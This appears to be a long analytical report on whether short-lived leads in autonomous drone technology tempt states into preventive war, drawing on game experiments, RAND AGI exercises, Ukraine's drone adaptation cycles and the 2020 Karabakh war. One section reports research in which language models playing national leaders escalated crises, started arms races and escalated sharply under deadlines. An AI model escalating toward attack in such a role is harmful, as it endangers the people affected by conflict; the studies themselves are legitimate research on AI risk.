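Researchers would need a record of what each government believed at the time. Leaders act on intelligence estimates of when a rival will catch up, so those estimates are better evidence of a window than the date the rival actually caught up. To find out whether windows change behaviour short of war, the data should also cover small raids, threats, mobilisations, offers of concessions and attacks that governments considered but dropped.

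Wars are too rare for a precise test based on them alone. Suppose rivals go to war in 1 percent of cases without a window and in 2 percent of cases with one. Researchers would need about 2,300 cases of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Smaller clashes are more common, so a study of them could use fewer cases, but a window might affect raids and wars differently.

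Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the hostility that made both sides arm. They might be able to do this if a third country stopped selling processors to B for reasons unrelated to the border dispute. A would gain a lead that neither side had planned, and researchers could compare its behaviour before and after the cut-off with that of similar states whose rivals kept their suppliers. They could work out some of the fielding dates from wreckage and published videos, but governments will probably keep the intelligence estimates secret for decades.

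## Laboratory experiments and crisis games

Researchers can study short-lived advantages in the laboratory by giving one student a brief lead over another, which they cannot do with countries. The players are strangers who meet through a computer and have no secret weapons programmes, so if they fight more often when a power shift is coming, old hostility and bad intelligence cannot be the reason. Surveys and crisis games give up some of this control to present more realistic threats.

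### A power shift worth a few dollars

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game that 72 students played for money. In each round, a rising player and a declining player had a dollar to divide. The rising player offered a share, and the declining player accepted or rejected it. Rejecting an offer represented going to war. It cost both players 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one.

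The declining player had a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30 percent from the second round on, and both players knew this. After each round the computer decided at random whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was 70 percent for half the students and 30 percent for the other half, so the expected length of a game was 3.3 rounds for the first group and 1.4 for the second.

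In the long games, the model predicts that the declining player will reject any first offer. The lottery is worth $2.13 to this player on average, while accepting even the whole dollar is worth only $1.56 because later offers will be poor. If the odds had stayed at 70 percent, 64 cents a round would have been enough to keep the peace. In the short games, the lottery is worth only 80 cents, so the declining player should accept a first offer of about 73 cents or more.

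Each student played against 11 others and then repeated the series. The table shows how often declining players rejected the first offer.

| First offer | Short games, first series | Long games, first series | Short games, second series | Long games, second series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| 50 cents or more | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| 70 cents or more | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

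By the second series, declining players rejected more offers in the long games than in the short ones, as the model predicts. The evidence for this difference is weak across all offers, with a p-value of 0.08 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.17 in a two-sided test. The difference is much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents.

The model predicted the rates themselves less well. Nearly four in ten declining players in the long games accepted a first offer, though they should have refused them all. A player who accepted 80 cents gave up about 77 cents in expected winnings. In the short games, both players should always have preferred some peaceful split to the lottery, yet about half of the first offers ended in a lottery. One reason is that rising players offered too little, an average of 56 cents in the first series and 63 in the second. State B could make the same mistake and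 provoke an attack that a better offer would have prevented.

Tingley thinks that players moved closer to the model's predictions as they learned the game. They did in the long games, but in the short games, rejections of offers of 70 cents or more rose from 24 to 35 percent, although players should have accepted any offer above about 73 cents. Tingley also had students in a game theory class play the long game, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject the first offer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have had no effect.

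When power is about to shift permanently in this game, a longer future gives the declining player more reason to fight, because it means more rounds of poor offers. Axelrod's argument that people cooperate more easily when their future dealings matter more therefore does not hold here. Tingley reports that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas independently found a similar effect using a different model.

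The temptation to attack during a brief lead therefore depends partly on how long the holder expects to be behind afterwards. Tingley points out that the declining player should not reject a generous first offer if the game can last only two rounds. With a 70 percent chance of a second round, accepting an offer of the whole dollar would be worth $1.07, compared with 99 cents for the lottery. State A's situation is closer to this two-round game if it expects to be behind for only three months. The comparison is rough because A and B will still be arguing over the province after those three months.

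### Adding a commitment problem

All of Tingley's students faced the same power shift, so the experiment cannot show how much conflict the shift itself caused. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used laboratory experiments designed to isolate the effect of the commitment problem. Conflict was much more common when players faced this problem. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

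If governments behave like these players, A might attack even if it knew exactly how good B's drones were and would become. Secrecy can add less to the conflict when a coming shift already leads many players to fight. But it may still matter earlier, because in Debs and Monteiro's model it tempts a state to begin a build-up that it would not risk in the open.

*Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (Reed, Clark and colleagues, 2016) also assigned the commitment problem to players at random. This avoids a weakness of the statistical studies of armed drones, in which a dangerous neighbour can influence which states face a power shift.

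Quek compared the laboratory results with Japan's decision to attack in 1941. This is a fairly easy test, because Van Evera had already chosen Japan as a case in which leaders saw a large window. A harder test would be a case in which leaders saw their advantage fading and still waited, such as the United States in 1953.

The small stakes are less of a problem because Fearon's condition for attack depends on the odds of winning and on the cost of war as a share of the prize. It would stay the same if every payment were a million times larger. But real leaders may not reason in proportions. Lebow argued that absolute losses weigh more heavily as they grow, and an experiment in which students lose 20 cents cannot test that.

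The small number of choices is probably a more serious limitation. A declining state can improve its own software, ask an ally for help or sabotage its rival's work, but Tingley's declining players could only accept or reject an offer. Given the option, some might have spent 20 cents on catching up. Tingley suggests testing whether communication between the players would reduce conflict, and cites a theoretical result by Thomas Chadefaux that the commitment problem can disappear if players bargain over power itself. In the drone race, this would mean negotiating over B's update as well as the province.

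Military officers might also play differently from students. Tingley notes that conservatives tend to support preventive action more than liberals do, and that the students leaned liberal. A more conservative group might reject more offers in both long and short games, but Tingley sees no reason this would change the effect of a longer future.

### Public support for striking before a weapon is ready

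The students in Tingley's experiment divided money without being told anything about armed conflict, so they had no moral reason to avoid attacking first. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks studied moral reasons of this kind in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). In 2010 they surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not.

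About a third of the British respondents supported striking the country's nuclear sites if it was not a democracy, and about a fifth if it was, a difference of 13 percentage points. In the United States, about half supported a strike on a non-democracy, and support was 11 points lower for a democracy. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and considered attacking one more wrong. Their expectations about a strike's negative consequences and chance of success explained much less of the difference.

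The American result conflicts with Brodie's doubt that the public would support bold action merely because a rival had become more capable. But survey respondents are not deciding whether to go to war, and a nuclear bomb is far more frightening than better drone software.

Every respondent read about the same six-month deadline, so the surveys cannot show whether the deadline itself made people more willing to attack. Researchers could find out by telling some respondents that the weapon would be ready in six months and others that it would take five years. A second version could say that the respondents' side would regain its lead after the next software update, to separate fear of a brief disadvantage from fear of permanent decline.

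### Exercises on a race for advanced AI

The American research institute RAND has designed several exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of one exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president. Participants first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had reached AGI itself and asked for direct government support.

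Participants disagreed about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI development but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

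Many of the practical proposals were meant to speed up American work. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. A state that fears falling behind can therefore respond to a deadline by trying to move faster, as Britain did when it ordered eight dreadnoughts in 1909.

Participants' recommendations also depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which resembles Van Evera's argument about hurried diplomacy. However, the exercise did not assign beliefs at random, so someone who already wanted a tougher policy towards China may have been quicker to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. If they had been told that China would catch up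 within three months, the case for an aggressive response would have been weaker.

A newer RAND game, Breakwater, is about preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a race in which the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down. RAND designed the game to study when players would do this, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the lessons from the first plays as initial observations and hypotheses. They are not estimates of how likely an attack is, because a game built around preventive attack may draw players' attention to an option that a real government would never seriously consider.

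The threat in these games is also much larger than in a drone race. Participants in Two Moonshots could imagine that losing would leave the United States behind for good. In a drone race, B's next update might make A's jammers useless, but A would still have its army, its factories and a chance to write its own update.

In Two Moonshots the participants have a year's warning, whereas in RAND's Cyber Surprise a rival gains a sudden advantage in AI, so the side that is behind can no longer prevent the power shift. It can try to catch up, make concessions or fight from a weaker position. B has the same choices once A's drones have their new software. Girven describes RAND's AGI exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into a still largely speculative policy field. They are useful for finding options and misunderstandings that planners have missed, but even six runs with different participants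 are too few to show how often a closing window would lead to an attack.

### Language models as players

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 game about a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and software for planning deliveries, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target.

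The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. It later attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended. These attacks were meant to delay American forces, so the game illustrates how a state could use cyberattacks to keep a window of opportunity open longer. It does not test whether a closing window makes a state choose war, because in the scenario Beijing sought to move against Taiwan from the start.

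The scoring rule also rewarded concentrated attacks. If the Americans had placed one token on each of the ten targets, the agent could have won two of them with only eight tokens. Real attackers and defenders do not face such a simple rule, and some of the agent's success may have come from the game's design.

Other researchers have let language models play every side. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 as leaders of imaginary nations. All five models escalated in some games, often unpredictably, and tended to start arms races.

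Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) bears more directly on time pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders in nuclear crises, some of which had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and won none of them, but it escalated sharply in the games with a deadline and won most of them. A deadline is not quite the same as a closing window, though, because a player who attacks on the last turn cannot suffer retaliation, whereas A still could after attacking B.

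*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long, bitter border dispute. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Possible reasons include the texts a model learned from, instructions that stress winning, and a scenario with few peaceful options. Researchers could separate these by changing one at a time and running the same crisis hundreds of times, which they could not do with ministers or generals.

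Experiments with language models would show how those particular models behave. Political leaders may behave differently, because they risk losing office and voters and soldiers' families can hold them responsible for a war. The experiments would be most useful to a government that plans to ask a model for advice in a crisis, because they could show whether the model recommends an attack more often when told that a lead is about to end.

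## Evidence from the battlefield and from procurement on how long a lead lasts

State A's three-month lead in the earlier examples was an assumption. The war in Ukraine offers a way to check it, because Russia and Ukraine have been copying and countering each other's drones since 2022, and journalists and researchers have recorded many of the dates. The relevant interval is the adaptation cycle, the time from the first effective use of a new system or tactic to an effective counter or copy.

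Most published figures for this interval are impressions. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites two experienced observers. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett concluded that the two sides developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a cycle typically took a few months and sometimes a few weeks. The interval can be estimated more directly from three well-documented innovations.

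### Radio-controlled drones and jamming

Pilots steer the standard attack drone of the war in Ukraine by radio while watching video from its camera, so a jammer that breaks the link usually makes the drone miss. Russian troops use portable jammers that protect a circle of 200–300 metres around a valuable target, and larger equipment that jams wide areas. At first both armies kept portable jammers for their most important equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor reports that they became common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate had fallen to 30–50 percent for most units and was as low as 10 percent for new pilots. The official mainly blamed jamming.

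This cycle has no clear beginning or end, because jammers spread gradually and the official did not say what the hit rate had fallen from. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, reports lower figures from Ukrainian operators, who said that most missions had a success rate of only 10–15 percent and that even highly skilled pilots reached just 30–50 percent. All of these figures are estimates by people involved in the war, not counts of flights.

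Jamming made the drones less accurate but did not drive them off the battlefield. The share of casualties they caused rose from less than 10 percent in 2022 to as much as 80 percent in 2025, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. An increase of that size would offset a halving of the hit rate.

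Companies outside the war took longer to respond to jamming. The American firm Skydio had designed its X2 drone around US Army requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a problem, and the drone performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a replacement that could change frequencies.

### Fibre-optic drones

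A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable's weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosives it can carry.

A social media post of 7 March 2024, which the EurAsian Times reproduced, showed a Russian fiber-optic drone that Ukrainian troops had captured. Russia began using these drones in large numbers only in August, when Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region and jammed the ordinary drones there. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian forces deploy fiber-optic drone detectors to counter Russian FPV threats* traces the new weapon to that Ukrainian success. Videos posted on 12 and 18 August appear to show early strikes. The Kyiv Post could not confirm the videos' origin but noted that the picture was unusually clear.

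Ukrainian troops in Kursk depended on a single supply route, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. Over seven months, Russian fibre-optic drones helped make the troops' position untenable, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, and the troops withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio without precedent in the war. A disproportionate share of published fibre-optic strike videos came from this small sector, though Russian bloggers chose which ones to publish. Russia also used other weapons in Kursk, so nobody can say how much the drones contributed to the result. Even so, Kursk is the clearest case in the war of an army using a temporary technical lead to gain ground and keep it.

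Ukraine's first counters to fibre-optic drones were improvised. The Kyiv Post describes a video of 30 January 2025 that appears to show a Ukrainian drone destroying one in the air. Robert Brovdi, the commander who published the video, wanted mobile radars every 2 to 4 kilometres to detect such drones. A 1,200-kilometre front would need 300 to 600 of them.

Ukraine was building its own fibre-optic drones in quantity by mid-2025, and within months it had approved more than 80 designs. Parts were easy to find, with spools of cable on sale on AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, according to The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026). But the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainians had at first resisted these drones because they seemed low-tech. Part of the delay of about ten months therefore came from slow decision-making.

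Both sides have since added better counters. Ukrainian teams use sensors and cheap interceptor drones, and the Lowy Institute reports that Russia now has similar teams and has learned to evade the Ukrainian ones. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables. More than ten Ukrainian units have a gun turret that finds and tracks drones by itself and fires after a soldier presses a button, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*.

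None of these has made the weapon obsolete. Russia extended the drones' range to as much as 50 kilometres in late 2025. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. Russia lost its monopoly in less than a year, but the technique still works two years after Kursk.

An adaptation cycle that has ended between one pair of enemies can start again between another. By April 2026 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah was using fibre-optic drones against Israel, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026). Israel had been able to watch the war in Ukraine and had about 20 months after Kursk to prepare, but it still called the drones the most serious threat to its troops in southern Lebanon and put up protective nets as a stopgap.

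### Machine vision for the last stretch of flight

Terminal guidance uses machine vision to follow the target after the link to the pilot fails. In combat, the software can usually lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the 200–300 metres that a portable jammer covers.

Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. Russian developers presented and tested a comparable drone, the Tyuvik, that June and announced mass production in May 2025. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted code. Encryption did not stop Russia from developing a comparable drone, because Russia had its own programme.

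The claim that this guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent comes from Bondar's interviews with people from several military organisations and companies. They agreed on the figures, but some of them had a commercial interest in the technology, and a "hit" may mean only that the drone came down within a reasonable distance of the target. The improvement would also be smaller if most units were already hitting 30–50 percent of the time, as the Ukrainian official said in 2024. A rise to 80 percent would then make their drones 1.6 to 2.7 times as effective, rather than four or five times.

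In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The Kyiv Independent has since called it fairly standard on small attack drones, with modules costing about $70. But Steckler wrote in August 2026 that drones flown entirely by pilots still vastly outnumbered semi-autonomous ones. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and there is no public count to check them against.

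Countermeasures are even harder to date. Decoys and camouflage can fool the software until its developers retrain it with new pictures, so the contest runs in many small cycles that leave few public records. Guns and interceptors work against guided and unguided drones alike.

### Why the estimates differ

The length of a cycle depends on whether we end it at the first working example of a response or at the response in large numbers, which comes much later.

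| Start | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine demonstrates machine vision, March 2024 | Russia tests a comparable drone, June 2024 | 3 months |
| Ukraine demonstrates machine vision, March 2024 | Russia announces mass production, May 2025 | 14 months |
| Russia uses fibre-optic drones in Kursk, August 2024 | A Ukrainian drone appears to shoot one down, January 2025 | 5.5 months |
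| Russia uses fibre-optic drones in Kursk, August 2024 | Ukraine builds its own in quantity, mid-2025 | About 10 months |
| Russia uses fibre-optic drones in Kursk, August 2024 | A counter makes them obsolete | More than 2 years so far |

Bendett and Kirichenko's estimates fit the first responses, but a year is a better guide for responses large enough to matter along a whole front. The machine-vision intervals may overstate how long Ukraine's lead lasted in combat, because they begin with a demonstration. Nobody has published the date of the first effective use.

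Five intervals from two innovations are a small sample, and it probably overrepresents long cycles, because journalists write about new kinds of drone but seldom hear about a change of radio frequency that worked for ten days.

### Leads in production, people and data

A lead in the factories, instructors, engineers and testing grounds behind a new drone is much harder to copy than the drone itself. In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 there were more than 500 companies, and output had grown about 900-fold. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and now takes as little as two weeks. The share of its drones that relied on Chinese components fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to about 38 percent in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum*.

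GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as slower to innovate than Ukraine, but says it then mass-produces whatever has worked. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says that Russia plans to make more than 7.3 million small attack drones in 2026, about as many as Ukraine expects to build. If Russia succeeds, Ukraine will have little or no lead in numbers, even if it still develops drones faster.

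Trained people take time to replace. Ukrainian soldiers cited by Steckler say a new pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Shortages of skilled people can hold back even the side that introduced a weapon. The Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed in October 2025, 14 months after Kursk, that the Russians facing it still relied largely on radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators for the fibre-optic kind.

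Autonomy could weaken this kind of lead. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. If guidance software handles most of what a skilled pilot does, an army with few skilled pilots can catch up faster.

A lead in combat data may last longer. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls Ukraine's battlefield data a strategic asset for training future systems. However, Ukrainian companies train simple guidance software on small data sets, some of them from social media, so a rival could build similar software without years of recordings. Data also goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage.

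Broad leads have changed hands during the war, though over many months. In early 2026 Ukraine expanded its strikes on supplies and troops well behind the Russian front. *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (Ukrinform, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War counted 41 such strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March. The count covers only strikes that analysts could locate from published images. The institute thinks these strikes slowed Russia's advance.

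The rising price of optical fibre has also hurt Russia more than Ukraine, the Kyiv Independent reports, because Russian forces rely more on cable. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, as much as seven cheap radio-controlled drones. Both armies import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, so a change in the Chinese market can shift the advantage between them even if neither side invents anything new.

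Neither side has won the war with such a lead. Russia took between 4,300 and 4,800 square kilometres in the fourth year of the war, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. That is less than 1 percent of Ukraine. Months of attacks on Ukrainian supply lines with fibre-optic drones, glide bombs and larger drones probably helped Russia advance near Pokrovsk and Huliaipole, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* argues. But the advances were slow, and OSW notes that Russia could not turn its tactical gains into a breakthrough.

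*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, draws on interviews and visits to Ukrainian units to examine why attacks stall. Drones and other sensors reveal troops as they gather, and precise weapons then destroy vehicles essential to the attack, such as mine-clearing equipment. Troops who get through soon run short of supplies because the defender attacks the roads behind them. Ukraine's drones can systematically strike Russian forces across a belt about 30 kilometres deep, which helps Ukraine more in holding ground than in taking it.

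Watling also found a few Ukrainian units that attack successfully. They seize a sector in about seven phases over five to ten days, using drones together with infantry, armour and artillery. A new technique that works for a month would last through several such operations, but a war on a 1,200-kilometre front requires a great many of them.

### From invention to fielding

Russia and Ukraine adapt quickly because they are at war. A government considering a preventive attack is usually at peace, and may take years to get a new drone from a successful test to a trained unit. In a study of the US military, Steckler, a former army aviation officer, groups the causes of delay into eight categories: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Steckler chose examples to illustrate each cause, so they do not show how long an average programme takes.

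Small drones are limited by how little computing power they can carry. The best object-detection programs that fit on them perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. Larger aircraft have room for better computers and more sensors, but a military can afford fewer of these aircraft.

Cultural resistance to a new technology can persist after a successful trial. In Iraq in 2006, a US Army aviation brigade paired helicopters with drones and raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The army did not begin pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2014, and then it used the drones mainly to help helicopter pilots see more. In 2016 the general who ran its aviation centre dismissed investing in more drones, saying the army already had thousands.

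In 2023 the Defense Department tried to speed up procurement with its Replicator programme, promising several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, fewer than Ukraine uses in a day. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already performed poorly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices bought the Switchblade's airframe and its munition.

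Political obstacles often come from decisions about old equipment. For more than ten years the US Air Force has wanted to retire its Global Hawk drones and buy something better suited to a battlefield with heavy jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it.

Industry would limit a large build-up even if Congress paid for one. American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, and Steckler quotes a drone manufacturer's estimate that this makes building drones in the United States 100 times more expensive. Wages add to the difference, since a Ukrainian drone maker pays its average worker about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000.

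Testing adds years for complex aircraft. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 to meet an urgent need, and it flew a year later. The navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget. That could speed up approvals, but Steckler warns that troops will not use weapons they do not trust. Ukraine can test cheap drones at the front because little is lost when one fails. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that goes wrong.

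After a system passes its tests, units still have to fit it into the way they fight. The US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps' courses last two to 15 days, far less than the three months that Ukrainian soldiers consider necessary. In 2024, while fighting the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure how it would behave in combat. A government may therefore have an update ready that its commanders are not yet willing to use.

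Human approval also slows the use of weapons already in service, so a faster drone adds little advantage if its crew must still wait for permission to fire. Pilots reported waiting five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

Steckler also describes a programme that avoided most of these delays. LUCAS is a cheap American attack drone that was reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. Its maker, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Russia had begun using the Shahed against Ukraine in 2022, almost three years before the Americans decided to copy it.

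### Do rivals copy slowly?

Steckler builds on two theories of how military technology spreads. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use a technology at scale. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that states gain a lasting military advantage by spreading a technology through their forces, not just by inventing it first. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* likewise treats integration as the real test of innovation.

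If this is right, a state that has reorganised its forces around autonomous weapons could stay ahead for years, because its rivals would have to change their training, promotions and supply systems as well as build the weapons. Israel's experience with fibre-optic drones and the American delay in copying the Shahed both fit this view. The theories are less helpful for guidance modules, which an army can attach to drones its pilots already fly.

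Software can also improve quickly once the organisation around it exists. The US military has been developing Maven, its AI targeting system, since 2017. An official told the press that computer vision had raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. But American forces hit an average of only about 340 targets a day early in the war with Iran, so they were not short of processed targets.

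War removes many of the obstacles to copying. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic resistance to give way first in a major war, while shortages of Chinese components and the high cost of labour would remain. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. But the country also rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

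State A's lead can therefore shrink faster once A attacks. Suppose B's peacetime bureaucracy would need two years to field jam-proof drones. If A attacks, B's government may cut its approval time from a year to two weeks, as Ukraine did, and B's engineers will have wreckage to study. A's leaders could plan around a two-year lead and find that they have less than a year.

### Which leads could tempt a government

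A lead can tempt its holder to attack if it is large, the holder recognises it and expects it to fade, and there is time to turn it into a lasting gain. A lead based on a single new technique will almost certainly fade, but a government at peace may not recognise the technique's value. Even in wartime, Russia had fibre-optic drones for at least five months before the fighting in Kursk showed what they could do.

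The size of the lead matters more than the number of months it lasts. In the version of the bargaining model where B sets the terms and its first offer lasts a year, A attacks only if its lead raises its chance of winning by more than six percentage points on average over the war. If a lead adds 20 points and lasts ten months, A would risk a war of up to 33 months. If it adds only five points, A would not risk even a short war. Nobody has measured how much fibre-optic drones raised Russia's chance of winning. But in the fourth year of the war, with those drones in use along much of the front, Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine, which suggests the increase was small.

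A lead in factories, trained crews and organisation can be large enough to affect the outcome of a war, and foreign intelligence can at least see the factories and training schools. Such a lead usually takes years to build and many months to lose, so its holder has time to bargain, find allies or invest more, and its rival has time to respond. It can still end in a preventive war, as Japan's naval lead did in 1941, but it is a familiar kind of temporary advantage that does not depend on fast-changing software.

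The leads that change fastest are therefore probably too brief and too local to win a war, and the leads large enough to matter change slowly. A brief lead is most dangerous in conditions like those at Kursk, where Russia already had an army in place and wanted a small piece of land, and Ukrainian forces depended on one road. A government at peace might see a similar opportunity in an island or a border enclave with a single supply route.

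Several kinds of evidence would overturn this conclusion. The most direct would be a case in which a state used a new autonomous function to conquer a large territory before its rival could respond, and then held it. Records of individual flights could also overturn it if they showed that one update had multiplied an entire force's hit rate within weeks against a prepared enemy. If peacetime militaries began to field hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones as quickly as the United States fielded LUCAS, large leads could appear within a year.

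A state could also lose a large lead suddenly if a supplier withdrew. According to Bloomberg, China has stopped exporting drones to Ukraine and its allies while continuing to supply Russia. Ukraine had already reduced its dependence on Chinese parts, but a state that still bought most of its components from one country could lose its lead by the time its stocks ran out.

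## Recent decisions to attack, wait or rearm in the age of drones

Since 2020 several governments with modern drones have decided to attack, to wait or to rearm. If brief leads in autonomy tempt states to attack, then in some of these cases the attacker should have had better uncrewed or autonomous weapons than its rival and expected to lose that lead. Its leaders should also have given the expected loss as a reason for attacking, and they probably would not have attacked without it.

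### Azerbaijan, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, long had an Armenian majority. Armenian forces won control of it and several surrounding districts in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and in 44 days recaptured much of the surrounding land and the strategic town of Shusha. Armenia gave up the remaining districts under a ceasefire that Russia arranged.

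Azerbaijan had a clear lead in drones. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* describes Azerbaijan's Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which find targets and fire small guided weapons, and its Israeli loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive into a target. Armenia's drones were mainly for reconnaissance, and most of its air defences were obsolete Soviet systems that could not reach a TB2 at its usual height. Russian-made jammers disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for only four days.

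Azerbaijan's lead was in uncrewed aircraft more than in autonomy, since remote crews flew the TB2s. It was also partly due to gaps in Armenia's defences. CSIS warns against exaggerating the drones' abilities, because they are very vulnerable to air defences designed to stop them, and Armenia had too few of these. Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, suggests that electronic warfare that blinded Armenian radars may have been the key.

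Azerbaijan had some grounds for expecting its lead to fade. According to *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*, Russia delivered four Tor-M2 air-defence systems to Armenia in December 2019, each with a range of about 9 kilometres against drones. Soon after the war, the military analyst Michael Kofman wrote in Russia Matters that drones were spreading faster than the means to counter them, but that these would eventually catch up.

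However, Azerbaijan had already held a lead for years without going to war over it. President Ilham Aliyev told the Russian magazine *Natsionalnaya oborona* in a 2021 interview that his country had begun buying Israeli attack drones more than ten years earlier and had surprised Armenia with them during four days of fighting in April 2016. Armenia then had four years to respond, but Kofman, quoted by USC Dornsife, found that the Armenian army failed to adapt in almost every respect.

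Azerbaijan was growing stronger in other ways too. Its military budget was 1.3 times Armenia's in 2003 and five times Armenia's in 2015, based on figures in Cheterian (2022), *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?* In window theory, a state in that position can safely wait. After the ceasefire, Azerbaijan waited until September 2023 to take the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh. Fear of losing its drone lead would have been a reason to finish sooner, although Russian peacekeepers were an obstacle.

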